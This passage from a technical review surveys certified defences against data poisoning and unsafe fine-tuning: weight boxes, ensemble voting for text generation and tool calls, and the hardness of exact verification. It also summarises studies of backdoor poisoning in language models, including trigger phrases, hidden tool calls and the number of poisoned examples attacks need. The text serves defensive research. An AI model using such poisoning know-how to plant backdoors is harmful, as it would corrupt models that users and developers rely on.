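The suggested choice is β = 1/√N. At a confidence of 95 percent, the exponential factor is then about 3.9 for any N.

Suppose N = 10,000, so β = 0.01. Assume the loss can vary by at most 3 whatever the training data, and the box for 500 replaced examples limits the variation to 0.02. Beyond 500 replacements, only the limit of 3 applies, but the discount reduces it to 3 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.02. So B is about 0.02 and the gap is at most about 0.08. If the program could compute a useful box for only 100 replacements, B would be 3 × e^(−1) ≈ 1.1 and the bound on the gap would be 4.3, which is worse than the limit of 3. The method therefore needs good poisoning certificates for far more than one example. It also needs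 the overall limit on the loss, which comes from a box that allows every example to be poisoned.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods, on the half-moons data and image classification. The bounds were also about as tight as numerical estimates that have no guarantee, and one such estimate repeatedly fell below the true gap. The bounds got looser with more layers, as interval bounds generally do. A smaller clipping limit tightened them, because it reduces what each replaced example can contribute.

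The theorem concerns the average gap over possible datasets, so the gap for a particular trained model could be larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also warn that an improved bound may not mean a better model, since a change to the training procedure might only tighten the intervals.

The largest experiments used three language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, to detect hate speech in tweets. Each language model turned a tweet into a list of numbers, and training adjusted only a small classifier that took those numbers as input. The certified box covered only the classifier's weights.

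## Certified regions for later fine-tuning, 2025

In December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues published a method for developers whose customers will later fine-tune a model on their own data, a case where Abstract Gradient Training doesn't help. The new method computes a certified box of weights around the finished checkpoint, then keeps the weights inside that box after every later update. The certificate holds for any new data and any training algorithm, but the fine-tuned model can only learn what weights inside the box allow.

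One intended use is medical software. According to the paper, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to a model only if the manufacturer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

An update mechanism U takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′, and returns a change to the weights. As before, lower values of the score φ are better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the mechanism δ-safe if

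for every dataset D′, the average of φ at the weights θ + U(θ, D′) is at most δ.

The average covers all examples the original task could produce, not just a test set. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything from D′, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is safe if the checkpoint is safe.

A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight settings that contains the checkpoint and in which the average of φ never exceeds δ. Any mechanism that always ends inside such a region is δ-safe. A region that contains only the checkpoint qualifies, but it allows no learning. If one region contains another, the best model for the new task in the larger region is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. The method therefore searches for the largest region it can certify.

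Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes, mainly boxes. They use interval bound propagation on a finite sample to compute an upper bound on φ. The proof is sound for that sample, but the region it certifies may be much smaller than the true largest region.

The two-weight network from earlier shows that a box can leave out safe weights. Its output for x = 1 is w₂ · ReLU(w₁), the checkpoint is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and the output must stay above 5. The full safe region has a curved edge and consists of all pairs of positive weights whose product exceeds 5. The largest safe box centered on the checkpoint is about w₁ = 2 ± 0.174 and w₂ = 3 ± 0.261, where the lowest output is 1.826 × 2.739 ≈ 5.00. The pair w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 4 is also safe, with an output of 6.4. But no safe box can contain both this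 pair and the checkpoint, because it would also contain w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 3, where the output is 4.8.

### Growing the box

The experiments use accuracy as the specification. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the search uses soft accuracy instead, which is the average probability that the model gives to the right label. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Interval bound propagation gives a range for every class score over the current box. The program takes the lowest score for the right class and the highest for every other class, which gives a worst-case value of φ for each example. Let B be the average of these values.
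2. The program moves the ends of the box in the direction that increases

   size of the box + λ × (δ − B),

   where λ is a penalty weight that is never negative.
3. If B is above δ, the program raises λ, so that the next round puts more emphasis on the specification. If B is below δ, it lowers λ, and the box can grow again.

This back-and-forth can end with a box that slightly violates the limit. The program therefore checks the finished box using actual accuracy instead of soft accuracy, and certifies the minimum accuracy this check proves. InterContiNet instead shrinks a large box until it passes.

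A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think the search enlarges the box mostly by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay almost frozen. Their program stops early and saves several boxes along the way, each with its own certificate. Later training can use the saved box that is closest to the proposed update or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

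When a model learns several tasks in a row, the program computes a new box after each task and keeps only its overlap with the earlier ones.

### Who applies the projection

A program projects an update onto a box by moving every weight that lies outside its interval to the nearest end. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of the two-weight network to w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 3.1, which gives an output of 4.96 and breaks the specification. Projection raises w₁ to 1.826 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output becomes 5.66. The guarantee is the same whether the program projects after every training step or only at the end. Projecting during training usually gives a better model, because the other weights can adjust to the limits.

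The certificate covers only models inside the box, so someone has to apply the projection that keeps them there. A company that hosts a model can do this itself when it fine-tunes on data that customers upload, because the customers never handle the weights. A malicious dataset then can't push the model out of the box. The company still has to check the final weights it serves, since rounding them after training could move some of them outside the box.

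Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune them without projecting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could offer downstream users a certified way to tune a model, and that this might support robust terms of use. Compliance would at least be easy to verify, because an inspector only has to check that each weight lies within its interval and doesn't need the training data or any record of the training run. This could help an honest supplier reassure a hospital or a bank. It wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove a model's safety training, because they can ignore the terms and keep the result private.

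Low-rank adapters need a different kind of projection. If a program clips the entries of W₀ + BA one by one, the remaining correction generally no longer has low rank, so the user has to store a full-sized model. The program can instead scale down the whole correction BA until every entry fits in the box. This keeps the rank low, and it always works because the box contains W₀. The proof still holds, since it covers any method that ends inside the region. However, a single oversized entry shrinks the entire correction.

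### From a sample to new data

The definition of a safe update concerns all examples that the original task could produce, but a program can check only a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the difference. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the sample has N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − β,

true average ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

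With 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points, so the program has to certify about 91.5 percent accuracy on the sample to guarantee 90 percent on new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a correction based on Chebyshev's inequality, which can be as large as 5 points for the same sample.

Hoeffding's inequality normally covers one fixed model, but a box contains infinitely many. The interval bound gives each example a single worst-case score for the whole box, and the inequality applies to the average of those scores. Every model in the box does at least as well as the worst-case score on every example, so one correction covers all of them.

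This argument requires that the sample played no part in choosing the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation examples should be held out during training, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network on a task and to compute the box, with no separate sample for the final certificate. The search widens the box until the bound on its own examples roughly meets the limit, so the bound is likely to be somewhat worse on new examples. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, their certificates are proofs about the examples used, and the Hoeffding correction would not turn them into guarantees about new data.

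A developer could fix this by setting aside 10,000 examples before training and using them only for the final check. If the program saves ten boxes and later training may choose any of them, the correction also has to allow for an error in each of the ten, which raises it from 1.5 to 1.9 points at the same overall confidence.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on the same kinds of task sequence as InterContiNet, starting with five pairs of MNIST digits (Split-MNIST). Their small network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. They averaged the results over 100 runs with different pairings.

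When the task was known, every continual learning method retained the old digits well. With two shared outputs or all ten outputs, accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. The new method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, and its certified minimum accuracy was less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's. The paper charts most of the certified and observed accuracies without printing the values, so these comparisons are hard to state more precisely.

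Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary gradient descent. Computing the certified box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

A variant of the method stores examples from earlier tasks. If the network learns a new task poorly inside the current box, the program uses the stored examples to compute a new box around the current weights. With 15,000 stored examples, this variant beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data, when the network had to identify the exact digit. But 15,000 examples is a quarter of the MNIST training set, and a developer who still has that much data could simply test the updated model. The program also has little evidence for each new box, because it draws only 200 stored examples per task to compute it. Even if those examples were independent of the box, the Hoeffding correction at 99 percent confidence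 would be nearly 11 percentage points.

For photographs, the researchers used Split-CIFAR, which divides the CIFAR-10 classes into a similar sequence of pairs. They trained a whole ResNet-18 on the first pair, then tuned only its final linear layer on the later ones. The appendix instead describes a small multilayer classifier and pairs picked by hand rather than at random. In both versions, the layers that process the image stay fixed after the first task, and the certificate covers only the small part that changes.

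In the setting with two shared outputs, the new method had higher average accuracy than the others, but its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy the other methods reached. A user who cares only about typical performance on these tasks doesn't need the certificate, but the other methods provide no guarantee against a much worse result on the next dataset. Identifying the exact class remained extremely difficult for every method.

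### Choosing which weights can move

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tried freezing some weights before computing the box, since a large box can be wide in useless directions. A frozen weight adds no uncertainty of its own to the interval bound, so the other weights can have wider intervals.

The researchers tested this on two Split-MNIST tasks, with the network required to identify the exact digit. With no weights frozen in advance, accuracy on the second task was only 20 percent, because the network had learned to answer with one of the first two digits and the box allowed it to change only slightly. When they froze the 5 percent of weights that mattered most for the first task, accuracy rose to 39 percent, though results varied widely between runs.

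Knowing the next task helped far more. The researchers used some examples of the second task to measure how important each weight would be for learning it, and froze the less important ones. The table shows the results for synaptic intelligence, which measures how much each weight contributes to reducing the loss during training.

| Weights frozen | Average accuracy on the second task | Standard deviation over 15 runs |
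|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | not given |
| 50% | 37% | 22 points |
| 70% | 53% | 29 points |
| 80% | 67% | 19 points |
| 82.5% | 73% | 18 points |
| 90% | 39% | 22 points |
| 95% | 7% | 14 points |

The certificate still holds for any later dataset, but the box is useful mainly for tasks like the one the developer anticipated. A hospital that plans to add a particular disease to a diagnostic model may well have suitable examples, but the publisher of a general-purpose language model usually can't predict what its users will want. The publisher could release several boxes, each for a different kind of task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

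The best result also depends on freezing the right share of the weights. Accuracy drops from 73 to 39 percent when the frozen share rises from 82.5 to 90 percent, and a developer with few examples of the next task might not find the best setting.

### Hate speech and sentiment in eight languages

In the paper's foundation model fine-tuning, the researchers train only a linear layer and leave the foundation model's weights unchanged. They pass each text through a language model once and keep the resulting embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the text. The linear layer turns the embedding into a label, and the certified box covers only this layer's weights. If the embedding had 3,000 numbers and there were two possible labels, the layer would have about 6,000 weights.

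For hate speech, they used embeddings from five models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Voyage AI's Voyage-3. They trained the layer and certified its balanced accuracy on Jigsaw, a set of online comments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent. They then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets while keeping it inside the box. The updates sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new dataset, but the certificates guaranteed that a substantial part of the accuracy on Jigsaw would remain.

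The sentiment test had the same design, with the layer labelling social media posts in eight languages as negative, neutral or positive. For embeddings from Gemini, Voyage and OpenAI, certified updates performed comparably to elastic weight consolidation and occasionally better.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because each test has only one baseline, which is elastic weight consolidation on M2-BERT embeddings for hate speech and on Voyage-3 embeddings for sentiment. When a certified layer on OpenAI's embeddings matches the M2-BERT baseline, that could be because OpenAI's embeddings are better. A fair test would compare the two update methods on the same embeddings.

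A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds. Each class has its own weights, and each weight enters the calculation for an example only once, so the interval worst case for each example is exact. The only looseness comes from letting each example have a different worst-case model. With one layer, looseness can't build up from layer to layer, as it did in nearly all the earlier region certificates and limited them. These tests therefore provide little evidence about boxes that cover weights in a language model's internal layers.

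Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models and preserve behaviour such as alignment. The claim about size is true in that the algorithm needs only a network that interval arithmetic can handle. But interval bounds loosen with depth, so they expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to become effectively frozen, while the last layers can still change somewhat. Such a certificate would be valid but would allow little more than the linear-layer tuning in their tests. They say useful guarantees for large models need careful design and choice of settings.

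The alignment claim depends on the specification. In all the experiments, φ measures accuracy on labelled examples. To certify that a chatbot keeps refusing dangerous requests, a developer would need a score for generated answers and a useful bound on that score over the whole box. If the specification limited only the average, a hostile fine-tuner could concentrate all the permitted harmful answers on the most dangerous requests. A stricter specification could set a separate limit for those requests, but the box would probably have to be smaller.

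### Safe actions in small grid worlds

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied certified boxes to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. An engineer provides a rule that marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, and the certificate requires the network to choose a safe action in all of them, which is stricter than a requirement on an average.

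The network gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. This choice is hard to optimize directly, so the search uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability is above m/(m + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(m + 1), so the most probable action is safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above two thirds is enough. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the network can also choose a safe action when the total is lower.

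This certificate needs no correction for sampling because the list contains every state where the network could make an unsafe choice. But it does require a set of states small enough to check completely, and a network that always takes its most probable action.

Anisimov and colleagues trained networks on one grid world and then fine-tuned them on another with the hazards in different places. In Frozen Lake, the network has to reach a goal without falling through the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. The table shows averages over ten runs. "Safe choices" is the share of the listed states in which the network still chose an action that was safe in the old task.

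| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Certified box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, safe choices | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, reward on old task | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake, reward on new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, safe choices | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, reward on old task | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple, reward on new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

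On the 4-by-4 version of Frozen Lake in the table, the certified network learned the new map perfectly and still avoided every old hole. The input identified the map, which makes it easier to learn the new one without disturbing the old behaviour. Poisoned Apple has no such signal, and the certified network's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The network still avoided the bad apples but collected fewer good ones; the specification didn't require it to collect good apples.

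On larger Frozen Lake maps, the certified network stayed safe on the old map, but its performance on the new one dropped modestly at 8 by 8 squares. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every map size and left the effect of its architecture on the size of the certified region to future work. They expect interval bounds to make the region more conservative for larger networks.

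## Poisoning certificates for text generation, 2026

The certified boxes for language models covered a small classifier on top of a fixed model, not generated text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) published what they describe as the first certificates for generated text. They return to the partition-and-vote defence instead of bounding the weights, fine-tuning one language model on each shard and having the models vote on what to write.

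A classifier's voting certificate can't be applied directly to text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The certificate for the fourth token holds only if the first three stay the same. If poisoned data changes the second token, the models choose the fourth based on different preceding text, so the certified votes no longer apply.

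Text generation also has far more possible outputs than classification. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and many of them mean the same thing. Advice on cleaning a worktop can be equally safe whether it opens with "You" or "To", but a classifier's certificate treats any change of label as a failure.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore call an answer stable at budget k if no adversary who makes up to k insertions and deletions in the fine-tuning data can change any of its tokens. They call it valid at budget k if no such adversary can make the ensemble produce anything on a stated list of harmful outputs.

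Validity suits most text because it allows harmless rewording, but stability is better for a laboratory procedure, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 might matter. If the original answer isn't on the harmful list, stability implies validity, so validity can hold at larger budgets. But a validity certificate covers only the phrases on its list. Proving that the ensemble won't write "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia with bleach" unless the list includes that too.

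### Counting votes for a chosen token

The ordinary voting certificate is enough to certify the stability of a single token. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which computes the minimum number of votes that must change for a chosen token to win. As before, each insertion or deletion corrupts at most one model, and a corrupted model may vote for any token.

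Suppose the harmful token starts with v votes and its rivals have V₁, V₂ and so on. If m models switch to the harmful token, it has v + m votes. It wins outright only if every rival ends with at most v + m − 1, so the adversary has to take the excess from each rival above that level. The answer is the smallest m for which

sum over all rivals of max(0, Vᵢ − (v + m − 1)) ≤ m.

Suppose models trained on 100 shards give three tokens 60, 30 and 10 votes. Moving 15 votes from the first token to the second ties them at 45 each, so the stability certificate stops there. Making the third token win takes 26 changed votes. Moving 25 votes to it from the first token only ties those two at 35 each, with the second token still at 30, and one more vote puts the third token ahead by 36 to 34.

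The difference can be larger when the top two tokens are close. With votes of 45, 40 and 15, an adversary can make the runner-up win by changing three votes, but must change 19 to make the third token win, because both leaders have to lose votes.

The printed algorithm gives different numbers because it adds the target's starting votes to the count. For votes of 60, 30 and 10, it returns 35 for the third token and 45 for the runner-up, which would make the runner-up harder to elect. The third token actually needs 26 changed votes and the runner-up needs 16. If the experiments used the printed formula, some of the validity results below are too high. The error disappears when the harmful token starts with no votes.

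### From one token to a conversation

To certify several tokens, the ensemble votes on the first token, every model adds the winner to its text, and they vote again. The smallest radius among the first L tokens is a stability certificate for all of them. If the poisoning stays within that radius, the first token can't change, so the second vote starts from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

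For validity, the program gives every model the beginning of the harmful sentence and computes how many votes must change before the next harmful token wins. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius over all positions. This is strict, because it requires that the ensemble not continue the sentence even if it had already started it. The largest radius would be enough to rule out the complete sentence, because the poison has to win the vote at every position.

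Waiting for every model to vote on every token is slow. Each model can instead write a phrase of several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on whole phrases. The same proofs apply with phrases in place of tokens. Longer phrases require fewer rounds of voting, but models that agree on the content may word it differently and split the vote. In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens, and validity checks took about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones, partly because the models tended to give the same stock refusal.

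Ghitu and Wicker also consider conversations. When a user replies "Are you sure?" to a harmful answer, the attack succeeds only if the ensemble repeats that answer. The same poisoned dataset must then make the ensemble vote for the harmful answer several times, so they adapt the joint certificate that Chen and colleagues developed for classifiers. They tested this on batches of 100 separate prompts, not on real conversations, where changing the first answer also changes the text that the next answer depends on.

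### Certified tool calls

The largest experiment used an agent, a language model that calls external tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they trained a rank-8 adapter for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own as harmful.

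| Layers adapted | Correct tool chosen | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | not applicable |
| Last 3 | 54% | 163 |
| All | 67% | 249 |

A radius of 249 insertions or deletions is 0.5 percent of the dataset, and it covers 124 replaced examples.

With 500 models the radius can hardly exceed 250, so in the median case nearly all the models chose the same tool. The models can agree on a wrong tool, and the ensemble called the wrong one a third of the time. The experiment is also close to an ordinary stability test because it counts every other valid call as harmful. The runner-up then determines the radius, and the targeted calculation adds little.

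On a single graphics processor, a call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Adapting only the last three layers made calls up to 5.9 times faster. Running all the models in parallel would restore the original speed but would need far more hardware.

### Certified answers after preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They took the pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which they divided into 20 shards. Run-Off Election's two-round vote gave the best stability results. In the table, "stable tokens" is the average number of tokens in the certified opening of an answer.

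| Model | First token stable, k = 1 | First token stable, k = 9 | Stable tokens, k = 1 | Stable tokens, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100% | 62% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 100% | 42% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100% | 54% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

Eight stable tokens is about half a sentence, and the guarantee covers only one inserted or deleted preference pair. At k = 5 the average was between three and five tokens.

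The researchers used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers as the harmful text. Validity certificates held at larger values of k than stability certificates did. At k = 7, plain voting certified 27 to 59 percent of first tokens as stable, while Targeted Partition Aggregation certified 66 to 83 percent as valid. The next table shows the results at k = 9, where the adversary controls almost half of the models.

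| Model | First token valid, each prompt alone | First token valid, 100 prompts jointly | Valid tokens, alone | Valid tokens, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.8% | 99.0% | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.2% | 95.5% | 8.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.6% | 92.6% | 8.6 | 21.2 |

The paper's headline result, over 90 percent validity at k = 9 over more than 20 tokens, is a joint result that limits how many of the 100 prompts an adversary can break with one poisoned dataset. An adversary can instead use all of the allowed poisoning against a single dangerous prompt, in which case the figures for individual prompts apply.

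The joint figures may also be too high. As printed, the optimization lets the adversary use only models that already vote for the harmful token, the reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. The figures for Gemma2-2B are also hard to reconcile. At k = 9, 74 percent of prompts had no individual certificate. Ghitu and Wicker describe that certificate as tight, which implies that some choice of nine of the 20 models breaks each of those prompts. A random choice of nine would then break each one at least one time in seven, and so should break over 10 percent of all prompts on average. The worst choice should break at least as many, but the joint certificate allows only 4.5 percent. A different treatment of ties might explain part of the gap.

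Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. The comparison is weak because the supervised experiment also used 25 times as many shards and a different dataset, and its model chose among tools instead of generating free text. They report no experiment that changes only the training method.

### A test against a real attack

Ghitu and Wicker tested the ensemble against an actual attack instead of the worst case by poisoning about 10 percent of the preference pairs so that a trigger phrase would make the models mention a chosen company, person or topic.

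Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. The success rate fell from 48.9 to 5.7 percent in the comparison where the single model did worst, and from 40.5 to 2.9 percent in another. No certificate covers this result, because that much poison reaches all 20 shards. Each model in the ensemble saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned pairs and trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. Some of the protection may therefore come from each model learning less from the poison, and voting may then remove much of what remains.

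A percentage measured on ordinary test prompts doesn't cover prompts that contain an attacker's trigger, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting proof partly solves this because it doesn't assume that the data is clean. A user could therefore compute the radius for each prompt as it arrives, even if it contains a trigger. If the radius is at least k and the adversary made at most k changes, clean data would have led to the same answer.

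### The shared starting point

Every model in an experiment starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, which the certificate doesn't cover. If that checkpoint already contains a backdoor, all 500 models may inherit it and vote for the same harmful call. The certificate would then give the harmful call a radius close to the maximum. Pretraining a separate model on each shard of the pretraining data would remove the need to trust a shared checkpoint, but hardly anyone could afford it.

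Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, obtained a different kind of guarantee, which applies to a single model instead of an ensemble. Their program proposes small changes to a trained model, compares the versions on the whole dataset, and keeps only the outcome of each comparison. If a majority of s examples decides each comparison, an adversary who controls m of them matters only when the vote is nearly even. With b comparisons and independent votes,

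probability that the poison changes the final model ≤ b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

They improved Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems with a few hundred evaluations. The bound is too loose to protect runs of that length. With one corrupted example, the dataset would need over 50 million examples to bring the probability down to 5 percent for 300 comparisons, and about 57,000 for ten comparisons.

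### How many poisoned examples attacks need

Whether a certified budget is useful depends on how much poison a real attack takes. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest study of this for pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. The poison planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

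The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The number of poisoned documents determined the outcome, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

Anthropic warns in its summary of the study that the same may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues taught poisoned models to switch from English to German, further training on correct examples cut the attack's success to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo and to nearly zero in the open model Pythia. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned 4-billion-weight models through all the later stages of training. When poison made up 0.0005 or 0.01 percent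 of a 100-billion-token corpus, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. If those rates count tokens, the lower one is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. The experiment had only one run per setting.

Certificates for fine-tuning need to be compared with attacks on fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant in fine-tuning too, across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B 161 times on data meant to plant a hidden tool call, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to the length of the prompt. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used no trigger and made models insert a chosen word, such as the name of a country, whenever they performed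 a particular task.

| Study | Attack | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Inserted word, 12 models, 1,000 clean examples | 10 | 39% success on average; over 70% in the worst setting for 11 models |
| Souly and colleagues | Language switch, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Backdoor based on prompt length | 90 | 91% success on average |
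| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call, Qwen3-4B | Under 750 | Failed in every run |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call, Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 or more | Often succeeded |

The certified budgets for preference training are at most nine changes, which is below every number in this table. The median budget for tool calls is 249, which is above most of them. For at least half of the tested calls, the ensemble therefore provably withstands the amount of poison that took over single models in several other studies. For tool calls, however, an undefended model in *SilentCall* withstood far more poison than the certificate covers.

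The number of poisoned examples an attack needed in an experiment isn't a safe limit, because a better attack may need fewer. In three experiments on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which ones were used. The attack's success ranged from 3 to 80 percent. The number needed also depends on training settings. In one test by Souly and colleagues, a 16-fold higher learning rate cut the number of examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20.

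If ordinary fine-tuning tolerates a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, voting becomes more attractive as datasets grow. With shards of a fixed size, ten times the data gives ten times as many shards and up to ten times the radius, but the user must run ten times as many models. The limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture also grows in proportion to the amount of data.

In practice, an ensemble may tolerate much more poisoning than its certificate proves. If capturing each model took 50 poisoned examples, as it did for some of the single models above, an attacker would need about 12,500 examples, a quarter of the dataset, to capture half of the 500 tool-calling models. However, none of these studies tested shards as small as 100 examples.

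A stability certificate also does not protect a model when fine-tuning on clean data weakens its safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested published attacks under common conditions and observed this effect with entirely harmless examples.

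## Limits proved in 2026 on exact verification and on slowing fine-tuning

A guarantee about fine-tuned models has to cover ordinary weight changes as well as poisoned examples. Region certificates cover both, but most rely on loose bounds. An exact method would fix this if it could run on large networks, but Wurm gave strong evidence in September 2026 that no exact method can do so in general, even when the networks are very simple. Developers can also try to slow harmful fine-tuning, but another theorem from 2026 limits how well this protects a model whose weights are public.

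### Why unknown weights are harder than unknown inputs

Wurm asks whether some weight setting in a box, together with some permitted input, puts a network's output in an unsafe region. He proves that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that can be reduced quickly to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. "Complete" means that the network problem belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated quickly into it. A fast exact method for boxes of weights would therefore also quickly decide whether any such list has a solution, which nobody knows how to do.

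The class includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. It probably also includes harder problems, because a solution to polynomial equations can be hard even to write down. For example, no fraction solves x² = 2. Even when the solution is a fraction, it can be very long: if we start from ½ and use twenty equations that each square the previous number, the last number is a fraction with more than a million binary digits.

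Polynomials appear because a network multiplies each weight by the value that reaches it. Suppose a node computes w · h + 1, where h comes from an earlier layer. If w is fixed at 3, the result is 3h + 1, which is linear in the unknown h. If w can vary too, the node multiplies two unknowns, and each later layer multiplies the result by another unknown weight.

The proof doesn't even need ReLU. It uses identity nodes, which pass on their weighted sum unchanged. The following small network, whose only input is fixed at 1, forces two numbers to satisfy a · b = 1:

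1. One edge carries the input through a weight a to a node, which therefore has the value a. Another edge does the same for b. Both weights can vary within their intervals.
2. A third weight, q, appears on two edges. One runs from the node with value a to a new node, which gets the value q · a. The other runs from the input to a new node, which gets the value q.
3. The output counts as unsafe when q equals b and q · a equals 1.

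An unsafe output therefore exists only if the box contains values with a · b = 1. A constraint such as a + b = c needs no extra weights, because it is already a linear condition on the outputs. Earlier mathematical work had shown that systems built from these two kinds of constraint alone are as hard as general polynomial systems. Sums and inverses can produce squares, since 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), and squares can produce any product, since 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

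With the added condition b + 1 = a and both weights ranging from ½ to 2, the only solution is a = 1.618…, the golden ratio, and b = 0.618…. The network's output is unsafe only at these weights. Both are irrational, so testing rational weights would never find the unsafe output, however fine the grid.

The table shows how difficult it is to decide whether an unsafe output exists.

| What can vary | Identity nodes | ReLU nodes |
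|---|---|---|
| Only the input | Easy, by linear programming | NP-complete |
| The weights, within a box | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

With fixed weights, a network with identity activations is a single linear function. A ReLU network is harder to verify because each ReLU can be active or inactive, but a violation can be checked quickly given a list of which ReLUs are active. Verification means proving that no violation exists, so for ReLU networks with fixed weights it is co-NP-complete.

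The problem remains complete for the same class even if the box shrinks as the network grows. This holds when every change to a network with P weights is limited to 1/P², which is a trillionth for a million weights, or to any other fixed power of 1/P. The reason is that two unknowns can still be multiplied together when their intervals are short. Interval bounds can still certify a small enough box if the checkpoint's output is well away from the unsafe region. In the hard cases, the output comes so close to the unsafe region that looser bounds can't settle the question.

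The result also affects the design of complete verifiers, many of which encode a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program with the weights as constants. Wurm points out that no such encoding can stay a reasonable size when the weights are unknown unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP. Treating weights as unknowns creates products of unknowns. The same products arose in computing the exact poisoning certificates for models with about a dozen weights.

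### What the hardness proof leaves open

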